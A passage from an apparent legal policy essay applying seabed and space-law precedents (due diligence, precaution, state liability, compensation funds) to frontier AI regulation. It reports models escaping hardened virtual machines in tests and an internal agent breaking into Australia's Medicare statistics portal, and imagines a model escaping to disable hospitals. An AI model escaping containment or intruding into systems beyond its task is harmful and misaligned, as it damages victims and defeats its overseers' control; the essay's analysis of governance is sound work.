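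Paragraph 117 ranks prospecting as the least risky stage, followed by exploration and then extraction. The stages of AI development have no such fixed order of risk. A new model that 200 employees use with few safeguards may be more dangerous than an older model that millions use with many safeguards. A regulator should therefore look at a model's abilities and safeguards as well as its stage of development.

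Measures that were once diligent can also become inadequate as knowledge grows. Before the autumn of 2026, a regulator might reasonably have accepted a hardened virtual machine as a safe place to train a model. Then OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from such machines in tests. After that, a regulator in any country would have trouble claiming that it was making its best effort if it still accepted these machines without further checks, even if that country's developers had never had an accident.

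Precaution matters most for dangers that nobody has yet measured well. According to paragraph 131 of the Chamber's opinion, a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" because the scientific evidence is incomplete. The incidents of 2026 clearly provide such indications for break-ins and escapes from containment. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, and governments could reasonably disagree about how much cost to impose on developers now because of that possibility. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, on which the Chamber relied, refers only to "cost-effective" measures.

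### Rich and poor states

Nauru had told the Authority that, like many developing countries, it lacked the technical and financial capacity to mine international waters itself. The Chamber still refused to give developing countries a lighter general standard. It found no basis for one in the Convention's rules on sponsors (paragraph 158), and it wanted equal treatment to discourage the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" (paragraph 159).

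The exception concerns precaution, which states should apply "according to their capabilities" under Principle 15. The Chamber accepted that this could mean stricter requirements for developed countries, but added in paragraph 162 that the test is a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. This is a sensible test for AI because a state can be classed as developing and still have advanced AI expertise. China, for example, has many AI scientists but holds an exploration contract in a part of the seabed reserved for developing countries.

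The exception could give developers a reason to train models in countries that host data centres but have few experts. In the earlier example, the developer Halyard carried out reinforcement learning in Malaysia, and limited expertise could excuse Malaysia from having the model tested. A treaty could avoid this by letting a state's capabilities affect who does the testing but not whether it happens. Malaysia could use British or American evaluators, but it could not allow a run that no competent evaluator had examined.

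### Why voluntary testing agreements would fall short

The Chamber held in paragraphs 223 to 226 that a sponsoring state cannot rely on a contract with the mining company instead of passing laws. The Convention requires "laws and regulations" and "administrative measures". Only the company could enforce a contract against the state, and if the contract is secret, other countries cannot check whether the state has met its obligations. The Chamber added that a sponsor acts in the common interest of all states, which a private contract cannot secure.

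These objections apply directly to governments that test frontier models by agreement. If the United States had accepted the seabed standard for AI, its voluntary arrangements of 2026 would fall short of it, however cooperative the companies were. Britain would also fall short if it relied only on the access developers have agreed to give its institute.

The EU's AI Act would pass this part of the test because it is legislation with penalties. China's rules would pass it for public services but not for training or internal use. California's law also has legal force. The Chamber let each country work within its own legal system, so a federal government could presumably rely partly on state law, though it would still be responsible for any gaps.

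A voluntary agreement can still supplement a law, for example by letting evaluators begin work before Congress acts. The Chamber objected only to a state relying on such an agreement alone. Its reasoning also depended heavily on the Convention's wording, so an AI treaty would need to expressly require legislation.

### Does general international law already require something similar?

No AI treaty contains the seabed standard. A state might still have a similar duty under customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to.

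The oldest relevant rule comes from a dispute over a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, ruling that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers, the International Court of Justice put the principle more broadly, holding that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

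The 1949 rule probably already covers extreme AI cases, such as a government that knows a developer's model is breaking into foreign hospitals' computers and does nothing. But the rule depends on what the state knows, and it does not clearly require a state to look for dangers or license anyone.

The International Law Commission (2001) set out a fuller duty in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm in other countries, including those where an accident is unlikely but would be grave. The state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. Article 6 also requires it to authorize the activity in advance, authorize any major change, and bring existing activities into the same system (reprinted in Centre for International Law, *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous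 Activities*, 2001). These requirements are close to Halyard's staged licence.

The articles fit AI less well in other respects. They cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which excludes harm from things such as economic policy. According to the commentary, a weapons stockpile is covered because it might explode, not because somebody might later use it in a war. By that reasoning, the articles might apply to a model that escaped and shut down a foreign power grid, but probably not to a model that a foreign criminal misused.

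Under the articles, when several states have competing jurisdiction, the state where the activity takes place must comply. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia would therefore have the main duty to authorize Halyard's training run. A treaty could easily depart from this rule and make the United States the lead state, because the articles are not binding. The UN General Assembly took note of them, but governments have never turned them into a treaty.

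### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It said in paragraph 428 that a state commits a wrongful act of its own when it fails to regulate private companies' emissions with due diligence, so nobody needs to attribute the companies' conduct to the state. The Court was responding to some governments' argument that a state is not responsible for those emissions.

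A similar answer would work well for AI. If a developer caused harm abroad, the victim's government could point to the home state's failure to legislate or inspect, instead of having to prove that the developer had acted on official orders, as the ordinary rules of attribution require. In paragraph 281, the Court said diligence requires a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and "adequate vigilance" to make it work. This is nearly the seabed standard, and the Court quoted the 2011 opinion with approval when it discussed precaution.

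Customary law also binds states that stay out of treaties. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, points out that the United States will remain bound by the customary duties after it leaves the Paris Agreement. The Court added that a state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way must itself show that its policies meet those duties. If a comparable rule developed for AI, a government that refused to sign a treaty would still have to explain how it supervised its developers.

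The opinion does not create that rule, however. It concerns environmental harm, and the Court called the required standard "stringent" after finding that the risk to the climate was "indisputably established". The Court relied on decades of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025 and records wide disagreement among experts about the gravest risks.

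The Court also gave less weight to equality than the seabed judges had. It treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in deciding how much diligence it owes, and accepted that a country that lacked the resources to obtain scientific information might not be at fault for failing to act on it. A state's duties become stricter as its capacity grows, and limited means do not excuse undue delay. Even so, an AI standard drawn only from custom would require less of some host countries than the seabed standard does, so states that wanted equal duties would have to state them expressly in a treaty.

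### A duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. They contend that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it can require action as well as permit it. Paragraph 131 of the 2011 opinion is one of their main authorities.

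Human rights law requires governments to protect people's lives from private threats as well as from their own officials. In a 2008 judgment on mudslides that killed people in the Russian town of Tyrnyauz, the European Court of Human Rights restated that, for dangerous activities, a state must regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". This duty closely resembles the authorization and continuing supervision that space law requires.

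The threat does not have to be immediate. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to act on "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. In 2022 it considered dangers that rising seas might pose to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risks of AI and legislate against them, but do not specify what form the regulation should take.

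Critics say the certain benefits of AI outweigh speculative dangers. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" means achieving a goal cheaply, not that a government may act only when measurable benefits exceed costs. They cite Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to critics who would do nothing, but it does not establish how large the margin must be, so a government could accept the argument and still choose reporting rules over licences.

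The legal status of precaution is a bigger difficulty, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority in their own footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only "a trend" towards customary status. The environmental law specialist Arie Trouwborst has argued that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but in the pulp mills case the International Court of Justice declined to read precaution as reversing the burden of proof.

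There is also little evidence of customary international law specific to AI. A practice becomes custom only if states believe the law requires it. Governments have passed AI laws for many reasons, including consumer protection, control of speech and industrial policy, but few have said that international law obliged them to.

The human rights argument can also use existing courts and committees, but these have little power over the two states that matter most, China and the United States. China has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory. Neither country is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. That court also refused in 2024 to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries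 over those countries' emissions, although the Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of cross-border harm.

Druzin and colleagues argue well for where the law should go but overstate how far it has developed. General international law probably forbids a government to ignore a known and serious danger from a developer on its territory, but it does not yet clearly require the government to license training runs or inspect laboratories. Precaution is easier to use to defend states that choose to regulate, because trade tribunals have let governments rely in good faith on respected minority scientific opinion when they protect health.

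### Who would write the minimum?

An equal standard has little effect if each state decides for itself what safety requires. Seabed law avoids this problem because the Authority sets environmental rules that no sponsoring state may weaken. No body has that power over AI, and governments are unlikely to create one soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several overlapping institutions, rather than one, to govern AI.

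Technical standards are one possible substitute. World trade law presumes that a country's food safety rules are lawful if they conform to the Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards. An AI treaty could similarly refer to standards for protecting weights or testing models. Even without a treaty, a court might use such standards to decide what diligence requires, since the climate opinion lists non-binding norms and recommended technical practices among the relevant standards.

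Experts can revise a technical standard without waiting for parliaments. But companies employ many of those experts, and most standards prescribe a process without setting an acceptable level of risk. A developer can comply with ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on managing AI, and still build a model that nobody can control. Standards bodies can also be slow. The European ones missed their deadline for writing the AI Act's standards, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

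A treaty annex that governments can change by vote would have more authority. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on substances they already control. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limits bind every party after six months, including those that voted against them. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* suggests something similar, with limits on training compute and a procedure for lowering them as methods improve.

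The timing would be difficult. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and that the parties meet annually and give six months' notice of any change. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could then be 18 months out of date, and the ability it was meant to catch would need only:

10²⁶ ÷ 3¹·⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size would use about 8 megawatts for 100 days, slightly below the level at which satellites reliably find an undeclared data centre. Regularly lowering the threshold would therefore also make it harder to enforce, and an annex would need a capability test as well.

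Agreeing on voting rules would be harder still. The United States and China would probably insist that any change have the support of most states with frontier developers. Only those two states have them, so a majority would require both, and each would have a veto. Negotiators could limit the damage by making the threshold fall automatically every year unless the parties agreed to stop it. Either state could then use its veto to keep the rules from being relaxed, but not to keep them from tightening. Another option is to let a state opt out of a change by objecting to it, as the whaling convention does, but the change would then not bind every state. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales lawfully.

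Scholefield and colleagues would avoid the vote by letting AI safety institutes set the threshold. That would be faster, but the institutes belong to governments and would have to agree with one another. When some of them formed an international network in November 2024, China was not a member.

Peer review requires the least agreement in advance. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their nuclear plants every three years and question one another about the reports. This can reveal weak supervision even where the law looks adequate, and it lets regulators learn from each other. But governments don't have to follow the advice. In 2007 international reviewers recommended that Japan clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies, and their responsibilities still overlapped at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. When Switzerland later proposed stricter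 design rules for the convention, the United States and others resisted, and the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

An annex is the best place for the few duties that must be the same everywhere. These might be a licence before any training run above the threshold, a tested ability to stop a model, minimum security for model weights, and a deadline for reporting incidents to other governments. Technical standards could supply the methods, such as how to test a shutdown system, and peer reviewers could check whether each regulator enforces the rules. This combination would still be weaker than the seabed system, because there would be no Authority contract to rely on when a state was lax.

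### Who could judge a breach?

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, other parties can challenge a sponsoring state's unreasonable conduct before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Every party must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if its own highest court had made them. Governments accepted these terms in a package that also gave them access to minerals and settled their rights over coastal waters. An AI treaty would offer less in exchange, at least to the leading powers.

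The International Court of Justice could hear a case only if both governments had consented to its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has done so in general, but a clause in the treaty could provide that consent. The complaining state might then not need to have suffered harm. The climate opinion confirms that any state may object to a breach of a duty owed to all, and The Gambia used this principle to sue Myanmar for genocide in 2019. But the Court linked the climate duties to protecting shared resources such as the atmosphere, and a privately owned model is not a shared resource, so an AI treaty should state that its duties are owed to every party.

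A victim state would struggle to prove its case in any court, because the home state would hold the test results and inspection reports. In the 1949 case against Albania, the Court accepted that a victim state often cannot get direct proof of what happened on another's territory, and allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Judges in an AI case could likewise draw conclusions from a regulator's refusal to produce its records, perhaps after independent experts had viewed them in confidence.

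Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) proposes studying the International Criminal Court as a model for enforcing an AI treaty, but says the court does not represent best practice. The court tries individuals, so it might deter officials or executives from deliberately concealing a forbidden project. It would be poorly suited to deciding whether a regulator had enough inspectors, and neither the United States nor China has joined it.

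Fact-finding would be easier to accept. Under the 2001 articles, a state can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission if a dispute remains unresolved after six months. Each side nominates a member, and those members choose a chair from another country. According to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, the fact-finding commission adopts its report by majority vote, and the parties must consider its recommendations in good faith but do not have to follow them. Six months is far too long to wait for AI, but a standing panel of engineers and lawyers could begin within days. It could establish, for example, whether a regulator had known about a failed containment test before letting training resume.

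Governments could also ask a court to explain the standard without accusing anyone. The Authority's Council requested the 2011 opinion in May 2010, without a vote or objection, and received it in under nine months. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they are highly persuasive, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice now whether states must regulate frontier developers, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request.

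## Could states be made liable for harm their developers cause?

Even a clear ruling on how carefully a state must supervise its developers would not settle who pays when a model causes damage abroad. Space law and seabed law assign liability for damage very differently.

### Absolute liability for falling satellites

Article II of the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The state must pay whether or not anyone was at fault, even if a private company built, launched and operated the object. Article III requires fault by the state or by persons for whom it is responsible when the damage comes from a collision in orbit.

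A launching state can reduce its absolute liability only by proving that the claimant state, or people that state represents, contributed to the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. Sabotage by an outsider does not reduce it. The launching state owes nothing under the treaty to its own nationals, who must rely on domestic law.

The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of learning which state is liable. Nobody has to sue the company first. If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member commission. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to that, and is otherwise a recommendation. Negotiators accepted this compromise because the Soviet Union opposed binding awards.

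States have formally used this procedure once. On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories. Canadian and American teams searched for months and recovered about 65 kilograms of it. Canada spent nearly C$14 million and claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular staff salaries. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

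The debris had injured nobody and destroyed no buildings, so Canada had to interpret the treaty's definition of damage broadly. It argued that radioactive fragments had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. The settlement left the argument unresolved. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning of the satellite's return and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor.

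Fault liability in orbit has been tested even less. In February 2009, a dead Russian satellite collided with a working American one owned by the company Iridium, and neither government made a claim under the treaty. There were no agreed rules on when an operator had to steer out of the way, so it would have been hard to say who was at fault.

### Liability for the sponsor's own failure

In the 2011 seabed case, some participants argued that sponsoring states should be liable even when they are not at fault. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed. Under paragraphs 181 to 184 of its opinion, a claimant must prove that the contractor caused damage, that the sponsoring state failed in its own duties, and that this failure led to the damage, a link that "cannot be presumed and must be proven".

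If all this is proved, the state owes compensation for the actual damage, with no upper limit. The Chamber noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution instead impose liability without fault but limit the amount. The state's liability also continues after exploration ends. A comparable rule for AI would keep a state liable for a negligent decision after the developer had retired the model.

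The Chamber acknowledged that victims could go unpaid if a contractor caused more damage than it could pay for and its sponsor had either done everything required or been negligent in a way that made no difference to the accident. Some governments wanted the sponsor to cover the shortfall, which lawyers call residual liability. The Chamber found "no room" for this in the Law of the Sea Convention and held that general international law could not fill the gap either. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. The Authority's draft rules for commercial mining include a compensation fund, but governments have not finished them.

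When Nauru asked for the opinion, it told the Authority that a country allowing mining on land generally risks only what it already has, whereas a seabed sponsor could "face losing more than it actually has". A small country hosting part of a foreign developer's training run would have the same worry. It might reasonably accept liability for failing to cut off a data centre when ordered to, but not for everything the finished model did.

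### Who would pay $50 billion?

Suppose a model belonging to Halyard, the imaginary developer, escapes during testing and disables payment systems and hospitals in several countries outside the United States, which licensed Halyard. The damage is $50 billion. (The White House estimated the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion.) Halyard has broken its licence and is liable for all the damage, but even with insurance it can pay only $20 billion. The table shows who ultimately bears the cost, in billions of dollars.

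| Rule | Halyard | United States | Fund | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state responsibility, no breach by the state | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Ordinary state responsibility, a breach caused all the damage | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Seabed rule, diligent state | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Seabed rule, negligence caused all the damage | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Seabed rule, negligence caused $15 billion of it | 20 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
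| Space rule | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Seabed rule, diligent state, with a $10 billion fund | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Ordinary state responsibility and the seabed rule produce the same figures, but the seabed rule would be easier for a claimant to use because its treaty states the government's duty. Under general international law, the victims would first have to persuade a court that the United States had any duty to supervise Halyard.

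In the row with partial negligence, American inspectors could not have prevented the escape, but they ordered the shutdown two days too late, and the damage grew from $35 billion to $50 billion in those two days. The United States might argue that it owes nothing because Halyard's $20 billion had already covered that extra $15 billion. An AI treaty would need a rule on which part of the damage the company's money covers first.

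Under the space rule, the United States would owe the victims' governments the full $50 billion, and could then try to recover as much as possible from Halyard under American law. The victims benefit much more than the final figures show, because they would deal with one solvent government and wouldn't have to wait for a bankruptcy court to divide up the company.

A fund helps only once it holds enough money. If nine frontier developers each paid in $500 million a year, they would need nearly seven years to collect the missing $30 billion. The alternative is to collect the money after an accident, which works only if the other developers can still afford to pay.

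### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A real case from June 2026 shows how these rules would apply to a small incident. OpenAI researchers had an internal model look for figures on public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the model lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

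The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. The Australian government has not found evidence that the breach affected individuals.

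OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and took another 30 days to tell Australia (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). It emailed the notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after it was sent.

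Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He had complained directly to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the intrusion and the late notice, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. OpenAI apologised within days in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in person, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

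*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It considered the immediate effects less important than the gaps they exposed in Australia's preparations. On 10 November the government said it would create an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly. The government is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent" harm by a model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

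These steps were all aimed at the company or at Australia's own laws. It is unclear whether Australian officials also raised the breach with Washington or asked anyone for compensation. Cory Alpert, a former White House official, noted in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody had suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. The usual basis for holding a state responsible for a company's conduct was therefore unavailable.

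### Is exposed data damage?

If the space rule had applied to AI, Australia would have had to show damage, but not that the United States had done anything wrong. Article I of the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or "loss of or damage to property". Reading a confidential file does not damage it or take it away from its owner. Even if the agent had copied the health records of every Australian, the copying alone would probably not have counted as damage. People could have claimed for money that criminals later stole using the records, or perhaps for a diagnosed illness, but not for the loss of privacy.

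Australia's best claim would have been for the cost of checking and repairing the server. Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 offers some support, since it was also for the cost of finding and removing something that should not have been there. But if Australia followed Canada's method, it could not claim for security staff it was already paying. Stone asked people in government what the investigation had cost, how much staff time it had taken and what other work it had delayed, but nobody could tell him.

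The seabed rule would have been harder for Australia to use. Australia could have argued that the United States failed in its duty by relying on voluntary arrangements instead of legislation, but it would then have had to prove that proper supervision would have stopped the agent. That claim has some basis, because OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline, which a regulator could have required earlier. However, a duty to report incidents within 24 hours would only have removed most of the 30-day delay after OpenAI learned of the breach. It would not have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about it.

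A state can also breach international law without causing material damage. According to the 2011 opinion, customary law still applies to such failures, and reparation can take the form of "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. That would suit an incident like this one better than money. But Australia would first have had to identify a customary duty that the United States had broken, and the best-established one depends on a government knowing what is happening on its territory.

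An AI treaty should define damage more broadly than space law does, to include the exposure of confidential data, the interruption of essential services and the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion. It could set a minimum amount of damage so that governments would not bring claims over minor incidents such as failed logins. OpenAI's agents attempted intrusions at several other sites, including some belonging to the US government, and most such attempts probably took their targets only a few hours to deal with.

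### Tracing, misuse and published weights

Cosmos 954 was easy to identify because governments had tracked it in orbit. An intrusion by an AI agent can look like one by a human hacker, and several models from different companies may take part in the same attack. Australia knows whose agent entered its portal because OpenAI told it. As Stone stresses, the company holds almost all the evidence about the agent's instructions and actions, and therefore about who should be liable.

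A treaty could make developers keep complete logs for several years and give an independent investigator access to them. If the logs were missing, the court could presume that the model had caused the damage unless the developer or its state showed otherwise. This would depart from the seabed opinion, under which the claimant has to prove causation. The departure is reasonable because a seabed claimant can at least send its own ship to look at the damage, whereas a victim of an AI agent has no access to the developer's servers.

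Misuse by customers raises a question of fairness. Suppose that a criminal in Brazil uses an American model to rob a bank in Kenya. The space rule, applied literally, would make the United States pay, since an outsider's wrongdoing is no defence. Few governments would agree to cover all the harm that their companies' customers cause abroad. A better rule would make states absolutely liable only when a model acts outside its developer's control, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. For misuse, the licensing state would pay only if it had failed to require reasonable safeguards, and Brazil would have its own duty to pursue the criminal.

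A victim's own carelessness raises a similar problem. The Medicare portal had a security flaw, and staff left OpenAI's warning unread for a day and a half. Under the space rule, these failures would reduce the compensation only if they amounted to gross negligence. That protects claimants, but it would give a government little financial reason to repair old systems. An AI treaty could let a court reduce compensation when the victim was merely careless.

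Once a model's weights are published, someone in a second country might remove its safeguards, and someone in a third might use the modified model against a fourth. Space law addresses part of this problem because a state that launches a satellite permanently remains a launching state, even if a foreign company later buys the satellite in orbit. If the same rule applied to weights, a government that allowed publication would be liable for whatever anyone later did with them.

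This would be far too harsh for ordinary open models, which are useful to researchers and small companies. It makes more sense for the few models that a regulator has found dangerous in tests, because publication cannot be reversed. A time limit of perhaps five years would keep the liability proportionate, since many other models would probably have the same abilities by then.

### Harm too large to compensate

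Liability deters only up to the amount that somebody can pay. The US federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year in taxes and other revenue. If it could realistically pay at most $1 trillion abroad, an accident that caused $10 trillion of damage would cost it no more than one that caused $1 trillion, and it would have no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. If a model killed most of humanity, there might be no claimant, court or government left. For such risks, requiring permission in advance and having the power to stop a developer matter much more than compensation afterwards.

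The leading powers also have less reason to accept absolute liability now than they had in 1972. Governments then ran most space activity, and the two superpowers controlled their own rockets. Falling debris might kill people in one town but was unlikely to bankrupt a country. Each superpower could also see itself as a potential victim, because the other's satellites passed over its territory every day.

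If this liability applied to frontier AI, the United States and China would be accepting it for private companies whose products they don't fully understand, and the possible damage has no obvious upper limit. Most other countries would only be potential claimants, gaining protection at almost no risk. Even in 1972, governments accepted absolute liability only for damage on the ground. So uncapped absolute liability is probably the part of space law that the leading AI powers would be least willing to copy.

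### Would liability lead to supervision or concealment?

Supporters of state liability expect a government that might have to pay for an accident to try harder to prevent it. Suppose that an inspection office costs $100 million a year and reduces the annual chance of the Halyard accident from 2% to 1%. Under the space rule, the United States expects to save:

1% × $30 billion = $300 million a year

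The office would save three times what it cost. Without liability, the saving would go entirely to people in other countries, and the government might not think the office worth funding. But if strict supervision also cost the American economy $1 billion a year in delays, a government that looked only at its own budget and economy would rather risk having to pay compensation.

National space laws partly support this argument. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires operators to indemnify the government against claims from abroad. American law requires launch companies to insure against the largest loss that officials consider reasonably likely, up to $500 million for injury and damage to outsiders. To set that figure, officials have to study the rocket and its flight path, so a concern about money leads them to examine safety. But governments also license rockets for other reasons, such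 as protecting people near the launch site. There has been only one formal claim in more than fifty years, so it is difficult to say how much the fear of paying has contributed to this supervision.

However, a government facing a large bill might deny that its developer was involved. Suppose the United States could try to hide the cause of the Halyard accident, with a 60% chance that the victims would discover it anyway. Admitting responsibility would cost $30 billion, while hiding it would cost an average of $18 billion. A treaty could change this by halving the bill for a state that reported promptly. Reporting would then cost $15 billion, less than concealment, but a fund would have to pay the victims the other $15 billion.

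The two liability rules also encourage governments to hide different things. If a state is liable only for negligence, inspection records are the main evidence against it, so officials may prefer not to record the flaws they find. Under absolute liability, those records no longer determine whether the state is liable, but the government has more reason to hide evidence that the model caused the damage.

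History suggests that governments conceal accidents whether or not they expect to pay compensation. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. It belonged to no nuclear liability treaty and never compensated other countries, but embarrassment and habits of secrecy were enough to keep it silent. The Medicare case also involved a month's delay, although no rule of state liability applied.

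The fear that liability would lead states to hide accidents is therefore a weak reason to reject it, though it is a reason to design it carefully. Keeping the duty to warn separate from the duty to pay also helps. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents, without waiting to agree on compensation. Under the Liability Convention, a state also can't escape a claim by hiding an accident until the deadline passes, because the one-year limit starts only when the victim learns the facts or reasonably should have learned them.

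### Making the companies pay

Liability could also fall on the developers. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a bill to make them strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. Negligence can be very difficult to prove when only the company's engineers understand what went wrong. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, because they have to pay for accidents however careful they were.

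From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply a milder form of this to products. New rules will treat software, including AI, as a product and let a person claim for harm from a defective one without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The rules cover the destruction or corruption of personal data but not its exposure alone, and only individuals can claim, so an agency in the position of Services Australia could not have used them.

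Strict liability makes it easier to win a case against Halyard, but Halyard can still pay only $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that the leading developers jointly cover what one of them cannot pay. If Halyard were one of five such companies in the United States, the other four would owe $7.5 billion each. The American nuclear industry already has a similar arrangement. After a serious accident, each operator can owe up to about $158 million for every reactor it runs. Together with the damaged plant's own insurance, this makes roughly $16 billion available.

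If developers shared the shortfall, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' security, and developers may notice a competitor's weaknesses sooner than officials do. Careful companies would complain, with some justification, about paying for reckless ones. The government would also have to let competitors exchange safety information without letting them agree on prices or release dates.

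A national law on company liability may do little for foreign victims, who would have to sue in the developer's home country or persuade its courts to enforce a foreign judgment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks at ways to pool compensation across borders, drawing on vaccine injury schemes, nuclear liability and environmental treaties. Nuclear law is a particularly useful precedent because the United States has already joined the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation. Under that treaty, the country where an accident happens makes a first sum available, and all member states then contribute to a second, mostly in proportion to their nuclear power capacity. An AI fund could similarly divide its costs by the compute in each country's data centres, so the United States and China would pay most, but China has not joined the nuclear treaty.

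The International Law Commission suggested a broader compromise in its 2006 non-binding principles on compensation for cross-border accidents. The operator would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry insurance. Industry funds would provide further compensation, and the state would ensure that more money was available if these sources were not enough. The state would thus have to see that victims were paid, but would not necessarily be liable for the accident itself.

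For frontier AI, a treaty could add a limited guarantee from the licensing state and remove the limit if that state had been negligent. The state would have to prove that it had not been negligent, because it holds the inspection records. Suppose the industry fund could pay $15 billion and the guarantee was limited to $10 billion. After the Halyard accident, the company would pay $20 billion, the fund $15 billion and the United States $10 billion, leaving the victims $5 billion short. If the United States could not show that it had supervised Halyard properly, it would owe that $5 billion as well.
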